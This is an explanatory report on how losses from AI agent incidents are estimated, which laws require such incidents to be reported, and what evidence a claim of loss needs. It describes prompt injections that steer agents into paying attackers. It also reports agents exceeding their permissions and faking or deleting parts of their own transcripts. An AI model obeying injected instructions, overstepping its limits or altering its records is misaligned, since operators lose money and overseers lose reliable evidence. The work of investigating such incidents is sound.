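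A range is appropriate when evidence supports both ends. The FTC put the true cost of fraud against older Americans in 2025 at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion. The upper figure is about nine times the lower one, even though the FTC had more than 100,000 reports of losses. The estimate depends heavily on the extent of underreporting, especially of large losses, which Novak quotes the FTC as saying "is not well understood".

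The Consumer Federation of America instead published a single estimate of $148.2 billion for all Americans' losses to online scams and crimes in 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes this as more than seven times the reported losses. The estimate for cryptocurrency is also about seven times the reported amount, so the Federation seems to have applied much the same multiplier to different kinds of crime. Unless victims are equally likely to report each kind, this will overstate some losses and understate others. The total includes $6.3 billion for "AI-enabled fraud", which normally refers to criminals using AI to deceive people rather than to attacks on agents.

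If the upper end is only a guess, a report should give no figure. ClawHavoc is one such case, because nobody knows what share of the people who downloaded a malicious skill ran the malware. A writer can still use the formula to show which measurement is missing, as long as the inputs are labelled as invented. Publishing the result as an estimate would be a mistake, because other writers would probably repeat the top of the range without the assumptions. In the forum example, "losses of up to $250,000" would be arithmetically correct even if nobody had shown that any operator lost anything.

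## Who must report an agent incident, and must the report state the loss?

Outsiders would have to estimate fewer losses if the people who knew about them had to report them. Most existing reporting duties fall on companies that build powerful AI models, and they apply only to very serious incidents. An operator who loses money because a stranger tricked an agent usually has no duty to tell any authority. Even when someone must report an incident, the law doesn't require them to state how much money was lost.

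| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Must the report state the loss? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No | No duty to publish |
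| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of one of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | The same harms | Without undue delay | No | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | The law limits access |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer, to a new state agency | The same as in California | 72 hours | No | No duty to publish |
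| Australia (planned) | AI companies | Security incidents that their systems cause | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test agents, to the parties harmed and two federal centres | An agent's "uninstructed" action, or a near miss | None | No | Where appropriate |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data, to the data-protection authority | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours | No, but it should estimate how many people and records the breach affects | Only the people affected, if the risk to them is high |

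### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or for safety functions in certain regulated products. The system's provider, roughly its developer, must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. According to the law firm Freshfields, if an attack on an online agent has no obvious location, the Commission's draft guidance uses the business address of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

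Harm to property counts only if it is serious, and the definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, sets no monetary threshold. A provider therefore needs some idea of the loss to decide whether it must report, but the official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, does not require it to record the figure. A provider that does not know the amount by day 15 may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it could do all of this without asking victims for financial records.

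Some providers of high-risk systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Article 73 requires these providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so even a serious theft might appear only in another regulator's files.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its chapter of requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 probably has little practical effect until then, because that chapter also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The postponed chapter also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but doesn't specify that they must include an agent's tool calls or changes to its memory.

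Many agents may never be classed as high-risk, because the category depends mainly on what a system is for, not on whether it can spend money. An assistant that manages a private inbox and a wallet could easily fall outside it.

Article 55 covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code's commitment on serious incidents the most detailed EU instrument on reporting.

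The Hugging Face attack is the first real test of this duty. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because nobody was hurt and the harm to property was arguably not serious. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

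The Grok theft is a harder case. Grok is a general-purpose model, so xAI arguably had a duty to report the theft if the loss of about $174,000 counts as serious harm to property. If a campaign instead took $50 from each of 100,000 operators, the total loss would be $5 million, but the definition has no rule on whether a provider should add up small losses or judge each one separately.

### The American state laws

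California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm. Two involve death or bodily injury, after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's internal files or the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

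Very few agent losses could come close to $1 billion. The two Bankr thefts had a combined gross value of about $344,000, and $1 billion is nearly 3,000 times that. Bankr would probably have had no duty to report in any case, because it runs a trading service and the laws cover companies that train frontier models.

The remaining kind of incident, which requires no injury or damage, is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A typical prompt injection wouldn't qualify, because it works by deceiving the agent and doesn't require the agent to deceive anyone.

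An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They thought the attack arguably happened outside a test designed to provoke it, but that it would be hard to show an increased risk of catastrophe. On deception, they pointed out that it was unclear from the public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

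METR published evidence on that question 16 days after the hearing, reporting that some agents had faked parts of their own records. This strengthens the case that there was deception, but it is weak evidence about catastrophe. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a developer must work out what an incident means before anyone is required to produce the information needed to work it out.

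The Office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable in general, but the current threshold is too high to be much use. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government and the public would already know about an event that killed dozens of people or did massive damage.

For a qualifying incident, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. In California, the public may not see even that. The Legislature's digest of SB 53 includes the findings that the state constitution requires when a law limits access to official records. The chair of the committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

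New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours for reporting. The shorter limit would matter in a case like the Medicare portal, if such a case qualified. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, so it would have missed a 72-hour limit. It would have met a 15-day limit only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

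### Australia and the US government

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI first gave notice about the Medicare portal by emailing a general public inbox. Australia's government has since announced a law that would require AI companies to report security incidents their systems cause. It also plans a specialist authority and large fines for companies that break the rules, and it may change criminal law. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they support a reporting duty.

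The Australian plan seems to have a much lower reporting threshold than California's, since it was prompted by the Medicare case, in which OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. But the plan concerns harm that a company's own system causes. It may not help in counting operators whose agents are attacked by outsiders, unless the final text treats a hijacked agent as the cause of the harm.

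Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no US federal law clearly required companies to report when an agent breaks out of its limits. Congress has passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but CISA, the agency responsible, still has to write the detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that a lapse in funding forced CISA to postpone public meetings planned for March and April, which would probably delay the final rule. The rule would apply only to certain organisations, and few people who run a personal agent would be covered.

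On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, which makes them due in February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority and that the task force was considering making it mandatory. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which is based on Wall Street Journal reporting, did not go as far. It said the task force intended to rely on voluntary standards.

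The Super Intelligence Force's statement on incidents puts political pressure on the large laboratories but doesn't create a legal duty to report, though some coverage gives the impression that one already exists. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that the task force had told laboratories to report incidents. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, relays the task force's statement that notifying the parties concerned and repairing the harm was not optional. The statement named no penalties and is unlikely to affect a small company that sells an agent.

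### When a stolen payment is not a "control incident"

Three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for handling incidents that arise while companies train and test agents. According to a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review, the practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it, so actions caused by a prompt injection are not control incidents.

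This definition works poorly as a measure of harm. The OpenAI model's unauthorised spending of worthless test tokens would probably count as a control incident, since the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The Grok theft would not count, because an attacker supplied the instruction. Nobody could confidently classify the theft from 14 Bankr wallets, because its cause is still in doubt.

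The agencies had a good reason to separate agents that overstep from prompt injection. A developer responds to an agent that oversteps by changing its training or tightening its limits, whereas a prompt injection is an attack, which ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, which presumably includes prompt injection, and another might cover misuse and malfunction. Readers may mistake a future count of control incidents for a count of all agent incidents.

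In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder objects that the practices address the laboratories and neglect their victims. He also points out that the recommended monitoring doesn't include the access tokens and account permissions through which a deployed agent acts. The second point is useful to operators, though his company sells security services. The first is somewhat unfair, because the practices call for laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them. A laboratory that followed this advice would give a victim like Hugging Face much of what it needs.

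According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies ask organisations, after meeting their legal duties, to send details of control incidents and near misses to two federal centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The agencies also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. An organisation could do all of this without calculating anyone's losses.

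### What an operator can do after a loss

An operator in the EU has the clearest duty to report when an agent leaks other people's personal data. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty applies alongside the AI Act's reporting duty, as the compliance site Agent Liability EU notes. The notification must describe the breach and its likely consequences, but it doesn't have to mention an agent or state the financial loss. The duty doesn't apply if the agent leaks a product design or empties the company's wallet, because no personal data has been exposed.

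A private individual who runs an agent at home generally has no duty to report an incident under the laws in the table. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The state laws cover only frontier developers. Someone who uses the same agent to run a small business could lose the European exemptions, because the agent may then handle customers' data.

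Anyone can report a theft to the police. In the United States, the FBI's online complaint form asks for the amount lost, which makes it one of the few reporting routes likely to produce a figure. But victims explain much of what happened in their own words, so an operator who thinks someone stole a password will report that, even if the agent made the payment itself.

A prompt injection might be easier to prosecute than an agent that oversteps. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. With a prompt injection, a person wrote the instruction and wanted the money. But it is less clear whether posting text on a public forum counts as gaining access to a computer, so a fraud charge may fit better.

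An operator has the strongest reason to report quickly when making a bank claim. Under US rules on electronic transfers, a consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or login has been stolen is normally liable for no more than $50. That limit can rise to $500 if the consumer waits longer, and further if they ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days.

These rules protect consumers against unauthorised transfers, but they don't cover transfers by a person the customer gave access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Regulators wrote this exclusion with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card. A bank could argue that an operator who connected an agent to an account gave the agent access in the same way. The operator could reply that the agent is not a person, and that a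 thief with no permission really made the payment.

Whoever wins the dispute, the bank will know the exact amount. It has little reason to ask whether an agent sent the instruction, so its records may include losses from agents that nobody can distinguish from other losses. The developer's log may show that the agent made the payment, but not whether the bank later refunded it.

Operators can also complain to the company that supplied the agent, but what they learn may depend on their contract. ExecutiveGov reported that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for contracts to include notification clauses, audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but people who accept standard terms online usually can't.

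Reports from users are worth collecting because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring systems, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also find little work on helping the public make such reports, for example when people lack the technical knowledge to describe what happened.

### Whether the forms mention an agent

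Official forms for AI incidents don't always show whether an agent was involved. The European Commission released a draft form for high-risk systems, together with its guidance, on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Article 73 had required the guidance by 2 August that year.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version. It also includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" The person filling in the form could mention an agent in the answer, but a researcher would have to read every form to find the ones that did. The OECD's proposed framework includes questions about how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted, so its reports would be easier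 to sort.

The templates come closer than the laws to collecting data on financial losses. Sidhu and colleagues find that the templates from the Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all include financial harm and a rating of its severity. A severity rating is still much less useful than the amount lost.

### Proposals for wider duties

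*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. It proposes that mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would probably make most of the laboratory cases of 2026 reportable. The paper also calls for better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, which would have helped Hugging Face and the administrator of the German wiki DseWiki.

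None of the seven recommendations includes reporting the victim's losses. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and an investigator could establish the losses if the law allowed it. By agreement, METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover the extent of the compromise, so a law would need to specify what an investigator may examine. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would have no regulatory powers.

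OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 is narrower. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The edits to DseWiki probably wouldn't, because anyone could edit the site and the agents took nothing confidential. If the proposal requires both conditions, it also wouldn't cover an agent that stole money without reading any private data.

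*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) goes furthest towards covering ordinary operators. It argues that laws like the RAISE Act use the wrong test for which models to cover. The Act's test is how much money and computing power went into training a model, so it may miss a small open model that anyone can download, even if someone gives the model a wallet and leaves it running. The model's developer can't observe what happens, so a duty on developers alone would produce no report.

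Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it has, and would spread reporting duties across the whole supply chain. This seems the right approach for losses from prompt injection, because the operator or the company hosting the agent is much more likely to know about those losses than the model's developer. It is also much harder to enforce, because a state can check on a handful of laboratories but not on everyone who has installed OpenClaw.

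A modest change would be to add the amount lost to existing forms. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that facts that are hard to establish early, such as the number of people harmed, could be optional at first or wait for a later report. They also mention a proposal for reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same three options would work for money, and would keep readers from mistaking a blank field for a loss of zero.

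### The case against broader duties

The most obvious objection to broader duties is the workload. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting could burden both companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to read each report. If 10,000 operators each reported one near miss a week and an official spent ten minutes on each report, that would be 520,000 reports and about 87,000 hours of work a year, or roughly 50 full-time staff. A government could afford those staff, but most of the reports would describe an agent ignoring a clumsy prompt injection, and the few important ones would be easy to miss.

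Restricting the duty to losses above a fixed sum would avoid most of this but would miss many small thefts. Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to reduce the burden. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically, and send only a short notice while still dealing with an emergency. Governments could also accept reports that combine several incidents without naming the company. But combined reports would make it harder to match a loss to a particular attack, or to notice that two companies had reported the same one.

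Confidentiality is a more serious problem for agents than for most software, because a full account of an incident may include the agent's messages, its memory and the files it opened, which could contain customers' data or trade secrets. Experts in Pustozerova and colleagues' study warned that reports could leak such data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. These risks are a strong reason not to publish complete logs, but they matter much less for collecting the amount lost, which reveals little about how the agent works.

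Fear of liability is probably the main deterrent to candid reports. A company that admits its agent lost customers' money gives those customers evidence for a lawsuit, and may attract attention from a regulator that competitors avoid by staying quiet. Matias and Zhang argue that RAISE gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem with laws that require a report only when a risk assessment finds something. Under such laws, a company can avoid having to report by assessing less carefully.

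GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly. The task force may favour a similar approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. But Emergent sells software for building apps, and its news page is thin evidence for a change of federal policy. Customers could also still sue a company that is protected from regulators, and if the company had to state the exact loss, it would be giving them the figure. Lawmakers could keep that figure out of court, but this would make it harder for the people who lost money to recover it.

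## What evidence should a report have before it says that operators lost money or data?

Few laws require anyone to state what an agent incident cost, so researchers, journalists and security companies have to decide for themselves how much evidence they need to report a loss. No published standard covers every stage from finding a security weakness to putting a figure on the loss, but two tests cover some of the stages. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains how the US cybersecurity agency decides that attackers are using a software flaw. Kumar and colleagues have a rule for when harm counts as real. The table combines these tests with rules inferred from cases such as Moltbook and Bankr.

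| Stage | Least evidence | What would refute the claim | Wording that fits | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Someone confirmed that the weakness was usable on a given date | The key had expired, or another control blocked access | "On 31 January anyone could have read the tokens" | Inferred from Moltbook's open database |
| Attempt | A preserved copy of the attack, and a sign that its author wanted it to work | It was a warning, a quotation or a research test | "Someone posted instructions telling agents to send money" | Adapted from CISA |
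| Agent action | A record of the act that points to the agent, not only to its key | Someone else used the key, or the agent only claimed to have acted | "An agent sent 0.05 ether to the address" | Inferred from the Bankr thefts |
| Realised loss | A real owner confirms the loss, and a separate record agrees | The owner approved the payment or controls the receiving address | "One operator lost money" | The need for a real victim comes from Kumar and colleagues; the rest is inferred |
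| Loss amount | The sum taken, the date, the price used and anything recovered | Someone counted a transfer twice or used the wrong price | "About $100 at the time, with nothing recovered so far" | Inferred from the Grok theft |

### Rating the source apart from the claim

A claim at any stage needs a source that readers can check. Kumar and colleagues' registry requires a retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation, which is a reasonable minimum. They prefer a source close to the event, such as the company concerned, a court or the researcher who found the flaw. They can still include an event if they find only a second-hand report, but with medium confidence.

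Looking for the quotation catches a common error, in which a report cites a source for something the source doesn't say. The figure of 135,000 exposed OpenClaw installations, for example, isn't in Bitdefender's advisory. But this check doesn't reveal errors in the source itself. The @bankrbot account apparently blamed the theft from 14 wallets on a trick involving Grok, so a report could quote it even if the explanation is false.

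Intelligence services deal with this problem by rating the source and the information separately. NATO countries use a scale, often called the Admiralty code, in which a letter from A to E rates how reliable the source is and a number from 1 to 5 rates how likely the information is to be true. A 1 means that independent sources confirm the information. If nobody can judge the source, it gets an F, and if nobody can judge the information, it gets a 6. A doubtful claim from a usually reliable source is rated B4.

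SlowMist's co-founder, Yu Xian, was quoting @bankrbot in his post about the 14 wallets, so the letter should rate the bot, even though a rater might give Yu Xian himself a B for his knowledge of cryptocurrency thefts. F seems right for the bot because its reply may have been automatic. Stolen keys fit the known facts somewhat better than the bot's explanation does, so the number might be 4. Two news sites repeated the explanation, but this shouldn't improve the number, because both relied on the same post.

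Two raters may well give the same claim different letters or numbers. The code is still useful because it makes a writer ask where a claim started, and stops the writer from believing the claim just because a trusted company repeated it.

### Exposure and attempt

An exposure is the easiest stage to establish, because someone can test the weakness and record the date. Wiz changed one post on Moltbook to show that outsiders could edit the site. Someone else's leaked password is harder to verify, because trying it may be unauthorised access. Until the owner or the company that issued the password confirms that it worked, a report should say only that it appeared online.

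The most useful model for reporting attempts is CISA's catalog of exploited software flaws, which US federal agencies must fix by set deadlines. CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE number (the standard public identifier), reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and affected organisations have a clear remedy, such as an update.

CISA counts failed attacks as exploitation. For example, an attacker may run malicious code against a machine that turns out not to be vulnerable, or against a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attacks. The attack must have taken place, and the attacker must have meant it to succeed. CISA therefore doesn't count scanning for vulnerable machines, security research, or code that merely demonstrates an attack.

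This test separates agent cases that news reports often treat as the same. A forum post with instructions for agents to send ether to its author is an attempt, while Zenity Labs' links to its own harmless page were research. EchoLeak has a CVE number and a fix, but it would not count as exploited because the published evidence is of a demonstration. The test needs some adapting for agents, since a forum post has no CVE number and CISA's definition refers to malicious code, whereas a prompt injection may consist of ordinary sentences.

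A flaw's presence in the catalog does not show that anyone lost anything. CISA describes the listed flaws as "causing immediate harm", but under its own criteria a failed attack on a decoy is enough. An attack is still a good reason to look for losses. In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to check, in certain cases, whether an attacker got into a system before they patched it. A marketplace that deletes a malicious skill could similarly ask everyone who installed it to check for theft.

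Evidence of an attempt can disappear quickly, as the deleted Morse code post in the Grok theft did. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, deals with the same problem in human rights cases, where investigators often work from public videos and posts. It divides an investigation into online inquiries, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

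The Berkeley Protocol was written so that courts could use the evidence investigators collect. A prosecutor typically has to establish that an item is authentic and show its chain of custody, the record of who has held it and what they did with it. AFCEA's short summary, *The Berkeley Protocol*, adds that investigators should identify the type of investigation and its end goal. The goal affects how much work is worthwhile, since a warning to users needs less than a criminal case.

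To follow the protocol for a malicious post, an investigator would search for the post and its copies, decide whether they matter, and save each page in full with its web address and the time. The investigator would then store an unaltered copy and check that the account and dates are genuine before working out what the author wanted. A cropped screenshot usually isn't enough, because it leaves out the address and time, and anyone can edit it. Even a well-preserved post doesn't show what its readers did.

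### Agent action

A payment signed with an agent's key proves only that someone or something used the key. To say that the agent paid, a writer needs a record from the agent's side, such as the log entry for the tool call that sent the money. To say that a post caused the payment, the writer also needs evidence that the agent read the post first and that its operator hadn't already told it to pay.

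A report can use Kumar and colleagues' labels to describe who acted. Under these labels, an agent acts if it makes the harmful request with no human choice in between, even if it only fetches a web address. ClawHavoc relied on people running a command, so "hijacked agents stole passwords" would usually be wrong even if someone had confirmed a theft.

What happened is often more certain than what caused it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and a news report can do the same. For the 14 Bankr wallets, a report might say that someone transferred the users' tokens without permission, and that stolen keys and a prompt injection are both possible causes.

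### Realised loss and its amount

An entry in VERIS, a format that security teams use to record breaches, describes who acted, what they did, which assets they affected, and whether those assets lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. A separate field records whether the disclosure of data is confirmed or only potential. Moltbook's open database would be a potential disclosure, except for the data that Wiz and the other researcher read.

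A report needs some evidence that an outsider obtained the data before it calls a disclosure confirmed. Server records might show a large download from an unknown address. A thief might publish a sample that matches private records, though the writer should check that the sample didn't come from an older leak. Companies can also plant a fake password in a file and watch for attempts to use it. If the password exists nowhere else, an attempt is strong evidence that someone read the file.

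To confirm a loss of money, a report needs both a record of the transfer, such as a ledger or bank statement, and a statement from the owner that nobody had permission to make it. The record shows that the money moved, but not that the owner objected. The owner's statement isn't enough by itself because the owner might misremember a payment or have a reason to lie. If the owner can't be found, the report can usually say only that the transfer looks like a theft.

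VERIS also has fields for the amount of a loss and for minimum and maximum estimates, so a team with only a rough idea needn't invent a precise figure. If there is no estimate, the right entry is "unknown". Similarly, when a source doesn't mention a safeguard, Kumar and colleagues record it as unknown rather than absent.

Incident reports can follow a good format and still be an unrepresentative sample. Kumar and colleagues note that the public database built on VERIS carries a warning that disclosure laws skew its contents. A similar database for agents would probably over-represent leaks of personal data relative to emptied wallets.

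### What operators and developers should keep

Most claims about an agent's actions depend on records that only an operator or developer can supply. Ezell and colleagues, writing mainly about accidents and other failures, list three kinds: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Pustozerova and colleagues add records that matter when someone has attacked the agent.

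| Record | Who asks for it | What it could settle after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log: prompts, outside text, reasoning, actions and times | Ezell and colleagues | Whether the agent read the malicious post before it paid |
| System documentation and access: exact version, settings, history of changes | Ezell and colleagues | Whether a recent change removed a protection |
| Tool information: what each tool can do, whose credentials it used, its state before and after | Ezell and colleagues | What the agent could reach, and whether the payment went through |
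| Memory reads and writes | Pustozerova and colleagues | Whether an instruction planted earlier caused the payment |
| Delegation: who passed the task to whom, and with what authority | Pustozerova and colleagues | Whose permission the agent was using |
| Messages between agents | Pustozerova and colleagues | Whether another agent passed on the instruction |

Suppose an agent reads a forum post on Monday and saves a note that it must pay a weekly "maintenance fee" to a certain address. On Friday it reads the note and pays. Friday's activity log shows the agent following its own note, so an investigator could easily conclude that the agent had made a mistake. The record of Monday's memory write, including the source of the text, shows that the payment resulted from an attack.

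Delegation can hide the cause in a similar way. If an operator's main agent asks a second agent to make a payment, the second agent receives a normal request from a trusted partner, so the investigator has to follow the chain back to find where the bad instruction came in. Pustozerova and colleagues also want to know whether the agent was using its operator's identity or its own, because the two may have different permissions.

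One recommendation is to record what the agent did as well as what its design allowed. For example, an operator might set up an agent's wallet to require approval for payments, then turn off that requirement for a busy weekend. The design documents would still describe a safe system, even though the agent was paying strangers without approval.

Tool records matter because an activity log may show only that the agent requested a payment, not whether the payment service accepted it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an investigator who would want to know what was in a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. The user may have some of this information, such as which accounts the agent could access.

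The agent's written reasoning needs more caution because, as Ezell and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. Reasoning that mentions the malicious post and explains why the agent obeyed it would still be valuable evidence, but a log showing that the agent opened the post and then paid is better evidence of the order of events.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include redacted logs, the exact version of the system and a basic description of its tools, and that the company keep the complete logs and more sensitive documents in case investigators ask for them. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. This seems wise, because someone may not notice a small theft until long after a standard 30-day retention period.

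Neither paper's list of records includes the amount lost. Both lists are meant to help investigators explain why an agent failed, which they can do without knowing how much money was lost. To document the amount, operators should also keep bank or wallet statements, repair bills and records of any refunds.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

An operator's log is weaker evidence if the operator, the attacker or the agent could have changed it. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the agents' transcripts, and reported that attempts to fake records of tool calls had limited success. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites that investigation and argues that evidence about agents shouldn't depend entirely on records the agents can alter.

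A tamper-evident log lets people detect changes but doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. An operator can keep the log private and publish only its hash somewhere the operator doesn't control, such as a blockchain. Anyone who later receives the log can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the published one.

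To protect the order of the entries, a program can include the previous hash in each new one:

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the hash after entry *n*. If someone changes entry 40, *h*₄₀ and every later hash change, so the last one no longer matches the published value. A program can also build a Merkle tree by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one remains. An operator can then publish a single hash for 1,024 entries and later prove that one entry was among them by revealing only that entry and ten hashes.

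The program has to write each event in a fixed format before hashing it. Otherwise two systems could record the same payment with the fields in a different order and get different hashes, which would look like tampering.

A matching hash proves that the log existed in exactly this form by the time the hash was published. If the operator publishes a hash every hour on the hour, an agent that makes a payment at 14:05 has until 15:00 to alter the entry undetected. Brömme also stresses that the hash doesn't prove the entry is true or complete. A compromised agent could record a harmless action instead of the real one, and the hash would still match. Network delays may change the order in which entries appear on a blockchain, so the log needs its own sequence numbers to show the order in which the agents acted.

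Publishing hashes has two further weaknesses. A dishonest operator could prepare two versions of a log, publish both hashes, and later reveal only the more convenient one. Requiring one numbered series of hashes from each operator would make this harder. An outsider could also use a published hash to guess a short, predictable entry. If the entry says only that the agent sent a sum to a known address, the outsider can hash the entry with each likely sum until the result matches the published hash. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this.

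Brömme, an independent researcher, presents a design without testing it. The basic technique is well established, but it's unclear how much it would cost to run for a busy group of agents, or how many important events it would miss. It would help most in a dispute over whether someone edited a log after a theft, and least when the agent never recorded the theft.

### One claim with three kinds of evidence

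Someone might write that "agents on a public site were robbed" when the evidence is 400 posts, published from 3 to 5 March, that told agents to send 0.05 ether to one address.

A writer who has only the posts could say, "Twelve accounts posted 400 messages telling agents to send 0.05 ether to the same address. Nobody has confirmed that any agent paid." The writer should also look up the address. If it has received nothing, the report should say so and give the date of the check and the network searched. If it has received three payments of 0.05 ether, the report can say so and add that the senders are unknown. A fair headline would be "Scammers target AI agents on public forum".

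Suppose the writer learns that one payment came from a wallet that its operator had publicly put under an agent's control. The writer could then say, "A wallet run by an AI agent sent 0.05 ether to the address nine minutes after the first post." This is much stronger evidence, but the operator might have made the payment as an experiment, or a thief might have stolen the key. If the operator also shares a log in which the agent opens the post and then calls the payment tool, the writer can say that the agent paid after reading the post. "Robbed" would still be premature, because nobody has asked whether the operator agreed to the payment.

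Finally, the operator confirms that she did not approve the payment, and her wallet records match the agent's log. The report can now say: "One operator lost 0.05 ether, worth about $100 at the time, after her agent followed instructions in a forum post. No other losses have been confirmed." This evidence supports a headline about one operator, but it doesn't show how many other agents paid. This wording also corrects the original claim, which described the agent as the victim even though the money belonged to the operator.

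### Objections to a strict standard

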